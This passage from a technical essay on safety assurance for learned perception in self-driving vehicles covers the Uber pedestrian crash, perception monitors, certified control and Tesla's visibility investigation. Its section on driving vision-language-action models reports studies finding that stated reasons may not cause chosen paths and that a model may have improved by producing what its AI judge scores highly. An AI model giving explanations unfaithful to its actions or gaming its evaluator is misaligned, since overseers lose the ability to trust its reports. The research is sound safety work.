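By the time the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid Herzberg within those limits. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car only gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake fully just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which the NTSB concluded had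 removed a layer of protection.

A week after the crash, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, took the police video as a sign that detecting and classifying objects was still challenging. According to the data, the car had trouble classifying the pedestrian but detected her in good time. A vote among the sensors might not have saved her either. If every sensor's detections had gone through the same path prediction, every vote might have wrongly indicated that she was safe until about 1.5 seconds before impact. A second channel that tracked any solid object by its position, whatever its label, would have had a much better chance of saving her.

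Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told the NTSB the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim about a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence about other cases.

The crash is also an imperfect test of fusion. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and inadequate oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, and attributed both to the company's safety culture.

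### Predictive processing

Bloomfield and Rushby think that conventional perception gives too much weight to the latest sensor data and too little to the world model, which holds everything the system has learned about the scene so far. They propose reversing the usual order, so that the world model first predicts what the sensors should detect next and the software then compares that prediction with what arrives. The software adjusts the model to reduce future errors. They call this predictive processing, a name taken from a theory of human perception.

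The simplest method related to this idea is the Kalman filter, a standard way to track moving objects. Suppose the shuttle's world model predicts that a cyclist will be 20.0 metres away, with a typical error of 0.3 metres, and the lidar measures 19.7 metres. The lidar has the same typical error, so the filter gives both values equal weight and places her at 19.85 metres. If the lidar instead reports something at 14 metres, the 6-metre difference from the prediction is about 14 times what ordinary errors would produce.

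Bloomfield and Rushby call such a large error a surprise. Small errors lead only to routine adjustments, while a surprise starts a slower process that examines the scene more carefully or tries a different model. Predictions can also direct the sensors' software, for example by giving the lane detector a place to start looking. Because every sensor's data go through the same comparison, the size of the errors is a principled basis for combining sensors.

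The approach could help with the man carrying the mattress. If he is missing from the world model, the model predicts that the laser beams will pass through his position and hit the road beyond. The beams return early instead, so the shuttle can investigate the mismatch even though no classifier has recognised him. In the Uber case, a model that predicted a stationary object would have been wrong each time Herzberg took another step.

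Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the design for autonomous systems but report no experiment with it, and they describe assured perception of this kind as a longer-term challenge. Kalman filters already work well for predicting positions and speeds. Predicting a whole camera image of a street is much harder and would probably need machine learning, which brings back the original assurance problem. The designer must also choose how large an error counts as a surprise. If the threshold is too low, the shuttle will keep slowing down for puddles and blowing leaves, but if it is too high, the world model can filter out the few laser returns from a distant child as noise.

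## Checking the perception output while the system runs

A perception monitor checks whether the system can currently rely on a perception output, whereas an action guard checks what the system is about to do. One kind of perception monitor compares the world model with each new set of sensor data and treats a large difference as a warning. The action guard could not save the man with the mattress because he was missing from the world model. To help in such a case, a perception monitor would have to detect that the model may be wrong.

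According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), safety monitors have traditionally checked a system's decisions but not its description of the surroundings. That works when a safety rule needs only a simple measurement, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle measured by a laser, but nobody can write a similar rule for camera pixels. Most perception monitors therefore look for indirect signs that an output may be wrong.

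### The main methods

Much of the research concerns inputs that are unlike the training data. A typical monitor of this kind works as follows:

1. Developers run the training images through a network and record the numbers that one of its middle layers produces for each image.
2. They fit a boundary around those numbers.
3. They choose how strict the boundary is, for example by letting 1% of the training images fall outside it.
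4. While the shuttle drives, the monitor calculates the same numbers for each new image and rejects the image if they fall outside the boundary.

Developers can also estimate how uncertain the perception network is. Its own confidence score is easy to use but unreliable, so they can instead run an ensemble, or one network whose weights vary slightly from run to run, and treat a wide spread of answers as a warning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) also include conformal prediction among the confidence measures in their safety-case templates. For example, suppose engineers measure the shuttle's distance error for 999 obstacles, sort the errors by size, and find that the 950th smallest is 0.8 metres. For a new obstacle drawn from the same conditions, the estimated distance then has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.8 metres of the true one. The 95% figure is an average over all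 the conditions in the sample, so the chance could be 99% at noon and 60% in low sun. The guarantee also applies only to obstacles the shuttle has detected.

A monitor can also check whether outputs are consistent over time. A cyclist who was 15 metres away a tenth of a second ago should still be detected unless something now hides her. A monitor that counted label changes would have detected a problem well before the Uber crash. Monitors can compare sensors too, and treat a lidar return from a spot that the cameras report as empty as a warning. Checks over time are difficult because real dangers can also appear suddenly. A child who steps out from behind a van looks much like a false detection for the first few frames, and it would be a serious mistake for the monitor to discard that detection.

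Physical plausibility checks test whether an output is physically possible. For example, an object's height is roughly its height in pixels multiplied by its distance and divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. If a "pedestrian" is 200 pixels tall and 20 metres away, and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the pedestrian would be 4 metres tall, so either the label or the distance must be wrong. Such rules are easy to write and verify, but they catch few omissions, because a world model that leaves out a person in the road is still physically plausible.

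Developers could also use a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words, to check whether anything in the road is missing from the list of objects. Such a model has learned from a far wider range of pictures than most object detectors, so it might well recognise a man carrying a mattress. But it is also a learned perception system that nobody can verify, and it may share pretraining data with the detector it checks. If it takes two seconds to answer, the shuttle travels 14 metres in that time, while a hard stop takes only 6 metres. A slow model would be better suited to questions such as whether haze is building up. The most important measure of any such monitor is how many of the detector's dangerous errors it catches, and its overall accuracy at describing street scenes is a poor guide to that.

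### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A detector can make mistakes on familiar images even when it handles unusual ones correctly. For example, the shuttle may detect a pedestrian in a carnival costume that appears nowhere in its training data, then miss one in an ordinary coat under familiar conditions. A monitor that checks only for unusual images would stop the shuttle because of the costume, although the detection was correct, and would not respond to the missed pedestrian.

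Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds of input that can cause problems. An object may belong to no category the network knows, such as a dog crossing the road when the training labels did not include dogs. Fog or a faulty sensor may degrade the image of a familiar object. A known object may look unusual, like an overturned truck or people in winter clothes seen by a detector trained in summer. Attackers may also alter the scene deliberately. The network also makes mistakes on ordinary images, which tests for unusual inputs are not designed to detect. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs, while still testing them against every kind of problem identified in the safety analysis.

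In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) measured how much this choice matters. They trained a small network to sort photographs into ten classes, and it was right on 79% of the normal test images. They then changed the brightness of the test images to imitate a change in lighting. They built two monitors to detect images unlike the training data. One used numbers from inside the classifier, and the other used numbers from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

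The auto-encoder monitor was much better at picking out the altered images, but it was far less effective at detecting wrong answers. The published scores imply that it caught about 57% of the classifier's errors but also rejected about 45% of its correct answers. The other monitor caught about 23% of the errors and rejected about 23% of the correct answers, which is no better than rejecting images at random.

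These were simple monitors tested on small photographs, and the team had set them to reject 30% of the training images, which explains some of the false alarms. Better monitors would presumably score higher. But a developer who tested the auto-encoder monitor only on altered images could easily have concluded that it prevented errors well.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that apply to any perception monitor. Each perception output gets two scores, based on what happens afterwards. The safety score S is high if nobody is harmed, and the mission score M is high if the vehicle makes progress. The measures are averages over the conditions in which the system operates:

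$$\text{Safety gain} = E[S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without monitor}}]$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = E[S_{\text{perfect perception}} - S_{\text{with monitor}}]$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = E[M_{\text{without monitor}} - M_{\text{with monitor}}]$$

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is what remains. Together they equal the hazard of the system without a monitor. Availability cost is the useful operation that the monitor prevents.

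Suppose engineers test a monitor on 1,000 frames from the shuttle's cameras. The detector is right on 950. Of its 50 errors, 40 are harmless, such as a wrong label on a parked car, and in the other 10 it misses a person in the shuttle's path.

| Detector output | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Harmless error | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| Missed person | 8 | 2 | 10 |
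| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The monitor catches 35 of the 50 errors, or 70%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the engineers count every error as equally hazardous, the safety gain is 35/1,000 = 0.035, the residual hazard is 0.015, and the availability cost is 0.095.

If the engineers count only missed people as hazardous, the safety gain falls to 0.002 and the residual hazard is 0.008, so four-fifths of the hazard remains. The availability cost rises to 0.128, because the shuttle could have continued safely despite the 33 harmless errors. Both calculations use the same monitor and frames, and differ only in how the engineers define harm. Guerin and colleagues want developers to state that definition openly.

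At ten frames a second, the monitor wrongly rejects an output about once a second, so the shuttle would hardly move if every rejection stopped it. The engineers could require three rejections in a row before the shuttle stops. Even if false alarms were independent from one frame to the next, it would still stop unnecessarily about every two minutes. In practice, a cloud of steam would probably cause a long run of false alarms. At 25 kilometres an hour, the shuttle would also travel 1.4 metres between the first rejection and the third.

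A monitor's effect on the pfd is limited in a similar way. The shuttle's camera channel misses 1.1 × 10⁻³ of demands. A monitor that caught nine in ten of those misses in time would reduce this to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. To reach the shuttle's target of 10⁻⁷ by monitoring alone, the monitor could let through no more than one miss in 11,000.

### Tests that follow the whole vehicle

Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor on a car in the CARLA simulator. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and the car's emergency brake relied on a learned detector to detect the pedestrian. The monitor applied the brake if image contrast was too low or if detections were inconsistent from frame to frame. The team ran the scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare, rain, noise and other disturbances.

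The monitor did well when judged frame by frame, catching about 76% of the frames that contained a detection error and rejecting about 9% of the correct ones. It did much worse at preventing accidents. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in eight runs (15%). The monitor prevented half of those collisions, and it reduced the time the car spent moving by 80%.

The 80% is probably higher than it would be in a real vehicle, because any alarm in this test stopped the car for the rest of the run. The car also stopped instantly, which makes the monitor's safety results look better than they should. Four prevented collisions are too few to give a reliable rate. But the large difference between the two sets of results has real causes, because an alarm is useful only if it arrives before the danger, and a few false alarms can disrupt much more than a few frames.

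A drone test shows that rejecting an output can itself be dangerous. The drone has lost its position and must land at once in a city. A learned component proposes landing spots, and a monitor re-examines each one at higher resolution and rejects those that seem to include a road or a building. If no spot survives, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the team counted only the unsafe spots it rejected, but only about a third when they considered where the drone would actually come down, because it had sometimes rejected the only good spot.

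The shuttle has a similar problem if it stops in a junction whenever the monitor flags the camera output as doubtful. It could instead slow to a speed at which its lidar guard can guarantee a stop. The engineers would then have to test the monitor together with that response. Guerin and colleagues also warn that a test result applies only to the perception model and conditions tested, so a later software update can make it out of date.

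### Correcting an output instead of rejecting it

A monitor that can only accept or reject an output discards any useful information in the outputs it rejects. For example, if the shuttle's perception system reports a car 12 metres ahead in rain, the distance may be wrong, but there is very probably a car. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the doubtful output to work out what the true situation might be, and then act as if the most dangerous possibility were true.

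Before the vehicle drives, developers train a Bayesian neural network on pairs of true situations and the corresponding perception outputs. The network's weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so sampling them repeatedly gives a set of slightly different estimates of the true situation. If the shuttle's perception system reports that the car is 12 metres away, the estimates might run from 8 to 13 metres. A risk formula then selects the riskiest estimate from which the vehicle can still stay safe. Here that is 8 metres, so the shuttle brakes as if the car were that close.

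The vehicle provably stays safe under three conditions. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect, the true situation must always be in the set of candidate situations, and any action that is safe for the riskiest candidate must also be safe for the less risky ones.

They tested the method in simulation, on a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but in only nine with learned perception, all nine in clear weather. In the other 45, it either left its lane or hit the vehicle in front. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe. On average, the car took only 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception, so the correction did not achieve this by making the car drive very slowly.

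In the 12 scenarios that the method failed to rescue, the true situation had at some point been outside the set of candidates. In a separate check on new data, the set contained the truth 91.2% of the time. The proof therefore does not apply to about one reading in eleven, which falls far short of the reliability that the shuttle needs. The team chose five of the six weather conditions because they were extreme, so 73% does not estimate how often the method would help in ordinary driving.

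The theorem's condition about risk also deserves more scrutiny. It is reasonable for following distance, because braking early enough for a car 8 metres ahead is also early enough for one 12 metres ahead. With steering, however, a sharp turn that keeps a vehicle near the left edge of its lane from leaving it could take a vehicle near the right edge out of the lane. If the candidates include both positions, no single "riskiest" candidate gives an action that is safe for all of them. The team chose the weights in the risk formula by trial and error.

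The correction also wouldn't help much with the man carrying the mattress, because if perception reports an empty road, there is no distance to correct. The software could include "there is a person whom the detector missed" among its candidates, but it would then have to do so on nearly every stretch of empty road, and the shuttle would keep braking when nobody was there.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

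Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, already uses a perception monitor on public roads. FSD relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. If that software fails, the driver may not know to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, is investigating whether the software works.

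Four reported crashes prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. On 18 March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, which is a more detailed stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents still to be analysed. In July the agency sent Tesla 24 groups of questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gives the deadlines as 12 August for most of them and 23 September for the other eight. The investigation was still an engineering analysis in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reported in March that it could end in a recall if the regulator finds a safety defect.

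NHTSA has so far alleged, but not established, a defect in which the software fails to detect a degraded view and warn the driver appropriately. It states more firmly that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA concludes only that the data "raise concerns" about the software, both as first released and after an update.

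Tesla began developing that update in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said publicly that a newer way of processing camera signals eliminates the problem of glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

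The nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor fails, because a drive on which the software detected fog and the driver took over would leave no crash report. The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them all consistently.

To estimate a failure rate, engineers would need counts like those in the 1,000-frame table, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requests them. Tesla must state how often each of two software versions correctly detected poor visibility, how often it missed it, and how often it raised a false alarm. NHTSA also wants to know which updates Tesla made to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether those updates made the software miss more cases of real degradation.

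Other questions are how long the system takes to alert the driver after the first sign of poor visibility, and what the driver then sees and hears. According to NHTSA, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. The agency has asked what evidence supported that change. At 60 miles an hour, a driver who takes two seconds longer to notice a silent yellow message travels another 54 metres, even if the monitor detected the glare correctly.

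## Using explanations and outputs that can be checked

A perception monitor usually has to assess an output from indirect signs, such as an unfamiliar image. It might do better if the primary system also gave reasons for the output, but an explanation reduces the trust that engineers must place in a component only if something independent can check the explanation. Suppose the shuttle's perception software reports a clear road and adds "no people within 20 metres". The network that missed the man with the mattress also generated that statement, so it is no more trustworthy than the report.

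When a system's output can be checked, it no longer matters how the system produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of AI systems that generate plans, schedules or program code, which conventional tools can often verify. A perception system's description of a street is harder to check than a schedule, because the check also requires facts about what is on the street.

### Certified control

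*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) starts from a conflict between three goals for a guard: it should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. The last two together require good perception, which makes the guard too complex to verify. In snow, for example, lidar beams reflect off snowflakes near the vehicle. A guard that brakes only when at least 10% of the returns come from nearby could miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer beams than that, but a guard with a much lower threshold would brake for the snow.

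Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so certified control separates the two tasks. The primary system selects lidar points that show a clear lane, using any snow filter its developers like, including a learned one. It then sends a small checker a "certificate" containing the proposed action, the selected readings and, where necessary, the conclusion that the readings support. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the primary system can leave readings out but can't alter or invent them.

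For driving straight on, the checker considers a rectangle that represents the cross-section of the lane ahead. It makes three checks:

1. **Distance:** every point is at least the vehicle's stopping distance away.
2. **Spread:** the points reach all four edges of the rectangle.
3. **Density:** no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set width or height.

A laser beam that returns from beyond the stopping distance must have travelled through empty air. Suppose the shuttle needs 9.5 metres to stop, and the checker allows gaps between points of up to 10 centimetres horizontally and 20 centimetres vertically. An upright obstacle in the lane that is closer than 9.5 metres and larger than the gaps in both directions would have blocked the beam to at least one of the submitted points, so if the certificate passes, there is no such obstacle. Jackson and colleagues checked this argument with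 an automated logic solver for sets of up to 100 points, and proved by hand that the checker's code performs the checks correctly.

This would protect the man with the mattress even though he is missing from the world model. To drive on, the primary system needs points covering the whole lane. If it includes the beams that hit him, the certificate fails the distance check, and if it leaves them out, the resulting gap of more than a metre fails the density check.

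Missing evidence therefore counts against driving on. Haze can make the shuttle's lidar guard miss an obstacle, but the lost laser returns also leave gaps in the certificate, so the checker does not let the shuttle continue. The disadvantage is that the shuttle may also stop on an empty road because a software bug has produced a poor certificate. Jackson and colleagues find this reasonable in general but admit it is more of a problem when stopping is itself risky.

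### What the tests and proofs cover

The team tested the checker on a one-tenth-scale model car with a real lidar. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the checker accepted the certificate when there was enough room ahead. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left gaps, and the checker rejected the certificate. These tests show that the mechanism can work, but the team gives no error rates. The car also ran a slightly earlier version of the checker than the one they verified, although they say the two behave identically.

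The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate. Only 98 of those lines are the team's own, and the rest belong to two general-purpose libraries. But a conventional guard that filtered snow would also need the libraries, so someone would have to verify them. The comparison involves no machine learning, and including it would widen the difference.

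The proof doesn't cover what an obstacle is made of, so the checker treats a paper bag and a rock of the same size alike. The proof also doesn't rule out a tall, thin pole, or a thin bar across the road, that fits between the points. The checker also needs the lane's location. If the shuttle is entering a bend and the certificate describes a rectangle straight ahead, the points may prove that the wrong piece of road is clear. The team designed further certificates for lane markings but had not yet verified their checkers.

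A signature shows that a reading is genuine but not that it is recent, so the checker must also verify when the sensor took it. Like the lidar guard, the proof does not cover a cyclist who is about to turn into the lane.

### Reasonableness monitors

Certified control needs evidence with a simple physical meaning. *Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018) proposes a looser check for outputs without such evidence. Each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbouring parts are doing, given their shared goal. If it can't, either a part or the communication between parts has failed.

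Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, describes a program that judges single statements about what perception has detected. It identifies who is doing what in the statement, looks up everyday facts about them in a database, and applies hand-written rules. Under one rule, something can move only if it is alive or something else is moving it. "A wall crossing the street" breaks this rule. A tree hitting a car passes if there is a storm, because the wind can move the tree. The program gives a short explanation with its verdict.

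Gilpin's program judged all 24 test cases about vehicle actions correctly. The cases were every combination of four traffic-light states, three movements, and a pedestrian being present or absent, so the result shows little more than that the rules worked as written. Gilpin had not yet run it on a deployed system and expected it to be less accurate there.

Gilpin, in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, puts a monitor around each subsystem and adds a "synthesizer" to settle conflicts between their explanations. She tried it on a simulation of the Uber crash. The camera system kept changing its label for the pedestrian, which its monitor flagged as unreasonable. The lidar reported a large moving object, which its monitor accepted. The synthesizer prioritised passenger safety, so it relied on the lidar and recommended slowing down and swerving.

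This is the right answer, but it was easier to reach in the simulation than it would have been in the real car. Gilpin did not have the crash data and assumed that only the cameras gave changing labels. According to the accident record that Bloomfield and Rushby summarise, the changing labels came from the lidar's classifier. A monitor that discounts any subsystem with inconsistent labels might have discounted the lidar as well. The synthesizer's safety rule also counts an object as a threat only if it is moving, nearby and large. A child standing still in front of the shuttle would meet only one of those conditions.

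Gilpin's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), extends the synthesizer to produce a tree of arguments that people can question afterwards. The tree could help the shuttle's engineers after an incident, even if the rules were too crude to control the brakes.

### The bicycle on the motorway

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar check, in which a second system uses general knowledge to review the output of the learned perception system. If a car's perception system detects a bicycle on a motorway, the second system may override the detection because bicycles are not allowed there. The "bicycle" might be a picture painted on the back of a truck. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the two systems would fail independently, but acknowledge that no experiment or theory confirms this.

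A check based on traffic law can reject correct reports, because bicycles sometimes end up on roads where the law bans them. A lost or drunk cyclist may ride onto a motorway, or a bicycle may fall off a car's roof rack. Suppose 99 out of 100 bicycle reports on motorways are mistakes. A rule that deletes them all will be right 99% of the time and will remove a real bicycle from the world model the other 1%. This failure would be hard to notice in testing because the rule is so accurate overall.

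The rule about moving objects has the same weakness. If the shuttle's perception reports "a mattress crossing the street", a monitor might reject the report because mattresses don't move by themselves, and so discard evidence of the man carrying it.

A safer design lets the second system mark the label as doubtful but not delete the object. The car would then treat the reported bicycle as an unknown object and use lidar or radar to check whether something solid is there. This does little harm when the bicycle is only a picture on a truck, because the car must avoid the truck anyway.

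### Heat maps and counterfactual explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. If the shuttle's detector reports a pedestrian and the map highlights the shop window behind her, the engineers have good reason to examine the training data. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a perception system might also submit the highlighted regions to a checker as evidence.

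That evidence would be much weaker than a lidar certificate. A genuine lidar return from 20 metres shows that the beam's path was clear, whatever software selected it. To confirm that a patch of pixels shows a pedestrian, the checker would need its own perception system that can recognise pedestrians. Heat maps also help little with missed objects. If the detector misses the man with the mattress, there is no detection for the map to explain.

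Engineers can test whether a saliency map reflects the network's computation. One test is to cover the highlighted region and run the detector again. If it still reports the pedestrian just as confidently, the detection did not depend on that region. Another is to replace the network's weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it probably shows the outlines in the image rather than anything the network has learned. Passing these tests makes a map more useful for finding faults, but it does not show that the detection is correct.

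A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a refused loan that the system would have approved if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A checker can compare that statement with the lender's policy. Similarly, if the shuttle did not stop but would have done so for an object 30 centimetres closer to its path, engineers can compare that distance with the required clearance. If it would have stopped for the same pedestrian in a lighter coat, they have found a fault.

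Bloomfield and Rushby warn that counterfactual explanations can be manipulated. Engineers should therefore make the change the explanation describes and run the system again, instead of relying on the system's account of what would have happened.

### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent driving models write a reason before they choose a path, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Researchers call them vision-language-action models because they take in camera images and produce both text and a path. NVIDIA's openly released Alpamayo models are one example. Turing Post describes a learned driver of the same name in the Mercedes CLA.

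Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, measured agreement between text and path. They checked five links:

1. The description fits the scene.
2. The justification fits the description.
3. The chosen manoeuvre fits the justification.
4. The path fits the manoeuvre.
5. The path fits the justification.

Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each link. On a sample of 100 outputs, it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of judgements, depending on the link.

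The researchers compared versions of their own model on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) rewarded only path accuracy, all five links held in 43% of outputs. Also rewarding consistency raised this to 61%, but increased the average path error by about 4%. The improvement may be partly an artefact. The reward came from a critic trained on Gemini's judgements, and Gemini also scored the results, so the model could have improved by learning to produce what Gemini scores highly.

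A harder test used 66 scenes to which Gemini had added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. The model trained for consistency gave both a suitable reason and a matching path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this difference of about two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement. Both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes. The images were artificial, so these are not failure rates for real roads.

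Even perfect agreement between explanation and action would not prove that the stated reason caused the action. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can produce a fully consistent explanation while computing its path in some other way. For example, the shuttle might generate the text "slowing for a pedestrian" when it is actually slowing for a red light.

### Testing whether the reason caused the path

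Song and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, looked for a causal link between written reasoning and planned paths by changing what models received in training. Removing the reasoning made little difference to the quality of the paths, but removing information about the car's own motion and route made them much worse. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not determine the plan. However, the experiment compares differently trained models, so it can't show whether a particular model uses its own reasoning when planning.

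Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a model's written reason affects the path it plans. They edited the reason and had the same model calculate a new path from the edited text and the original images. Even rewording that keeps the meaning can move a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

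| Model | Effect of deleting the reason | Effect of rewriting the decision | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | About 0% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Less than 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

Each effect is the average movement of the path, as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras. The last column includes only scenes in which the text stated a move to the left or right. ORION's results come from a different set of scenes.

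AutoVLA's paths usually agreed with its text, including in 187 of 202 cases on a second set of scenes, but rewriting the decision in the text had only a small effect on the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, and the text and path may agree because both follow it. Agreement can come from a shared cause, as it can between two detectors trained on the same images.

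Alpamayo-1.5 shows nearly the opposite. Its paths matched the stated direction less than half the time, but it responded most to a rewritten decision. Deleting its reason changed the path no more than a paraphrase did, so the model apparently does not need the text to drive. A wrong reason can still move it off course, by an average of 0.64 metres over the whole path and 2.1 metres at the end, which could be enough to put the shuttle on the pavement.

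The poor match for direction should be interpreted with caution, because part of the difference between the models may come from the manoeuvres they described. Alpamayo's statements include small movements, such as nudging right to pass a stopped truck. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right can still end up to the left of its original heading. AutoVLA's paths for "left" and "right" typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests that it was mostly describing turns at junctions.

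Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, then ran the model again. The new text never mentioned the missing object, so the stated reasons did depend on the images. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one example, removing a stopped truck changed Alpamayo-1.5's decision from "nudge right" to "nudge left", but its path stayed almost the same.

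For the shuttle, software could compare the text with the path and raise an alarm when they conflict, for example when the text reads "slow down" and the path speeds up. With Alpamayo-1.5, however, an alarm for every mismatch in direction would sound on more than half of the stated moves to the left or right. The alarm also would not help the man with the mattress, because if the text described the road as clear and the path continued straight ahead, the two would match.

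### When a person checks the explanation

If no software can check an explanation, the operator may ask a person to check it, but people are not dependable checkers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people typically either ignore an automated system or trust it completely, a problem known as automation bias.

A remote supervisor may also have too little time to review a reason. If they take four seconds to read it and decide whether to accept it, a shuttle at full speed travels 28 metres in that time. Human review is more practical before the shuttle leaves a stop, or after an incident, than when someone steps into the road.

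Reviewers may disagree even when they have enough time. In a study by Foutter and colleagues, four people judged whether written descriptions matched driving scenes, and their agreement averaged 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Engineers who use human judgement as the standard should therefore measure how consistent it is.

A correct explanation may also fail to change a reviewer's mind. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 at Kegworth in 1989. The left engine had failed and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew from earlier versions of the aircraft that cabin air came from the right engine, so they shut that one down. Several instruments correctly indicated the left engine, but the pilots kept to their first diagnosis, and 47 people died. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that an explanation has to take account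 of what the other person believes, including any mistaken beliefs. If the shuttle's supervisor thinks the lidar is dirty, another message about a lidar return may not help. Reporting that the radar has detected the same object would be more useful.

Gilpin asked 100 people to rate her monitor's explanations, and the average rating was 3.94 out of 5. But how convincing people find an explanation is a poor measure of whether it helps them notice errors, and a convincing reason for a wrong output could make the error harder to notice. The shuttle's operator could test whether explanations help by giving reviewers a mix of recorded perception failures and ordinary cases, and showing the explanations to only half of the reviewers. The operator would then compare how many failures each group catches and how many correct outputs it rejects.

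## Calculating and arguing the safety of the whole system

In the invented figures, both of the shuttle's learned channels miss the same obstacle on about 1 in 10,000 demands. The target for the whole shuttle is 1 in 10 million, so the backup guard has to prevent all but 1 in 1,000 of the collisions that the pair's misses would otherwise cause. Even if tests made engineers confident that the guard's pfd was 10⁻³, they could not multiply that by the pair's 10⁻⁴ to get the shuttle's figure, because the guard may also fail on the obstacles that the pair misses.

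Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to multiply probabilities for the two channels without assuming that the channels fail independently. They replace the guard's pfd with the probability that the guard has any dangerous fault.

### A channel that may have no faults

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the primary system was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and a claim that its design has no faults might be believable.

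Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it will never fail dangerously, however long it operates. Their argument has four steps:

1. If A handles a demand correctly, the system is safe.
2. If A fails but B is perfect, the system is still safe.
3. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
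4. B either has a dangerous fault or it doesn't, and this is the same on every demand. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on the next demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Here p_A is A's pfd and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.

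A hard demand makes two ordinary channels more likely to fail together, but it can't affect whether B was built with a fault. The third step also assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so no correlation between their failures could make the result worse.

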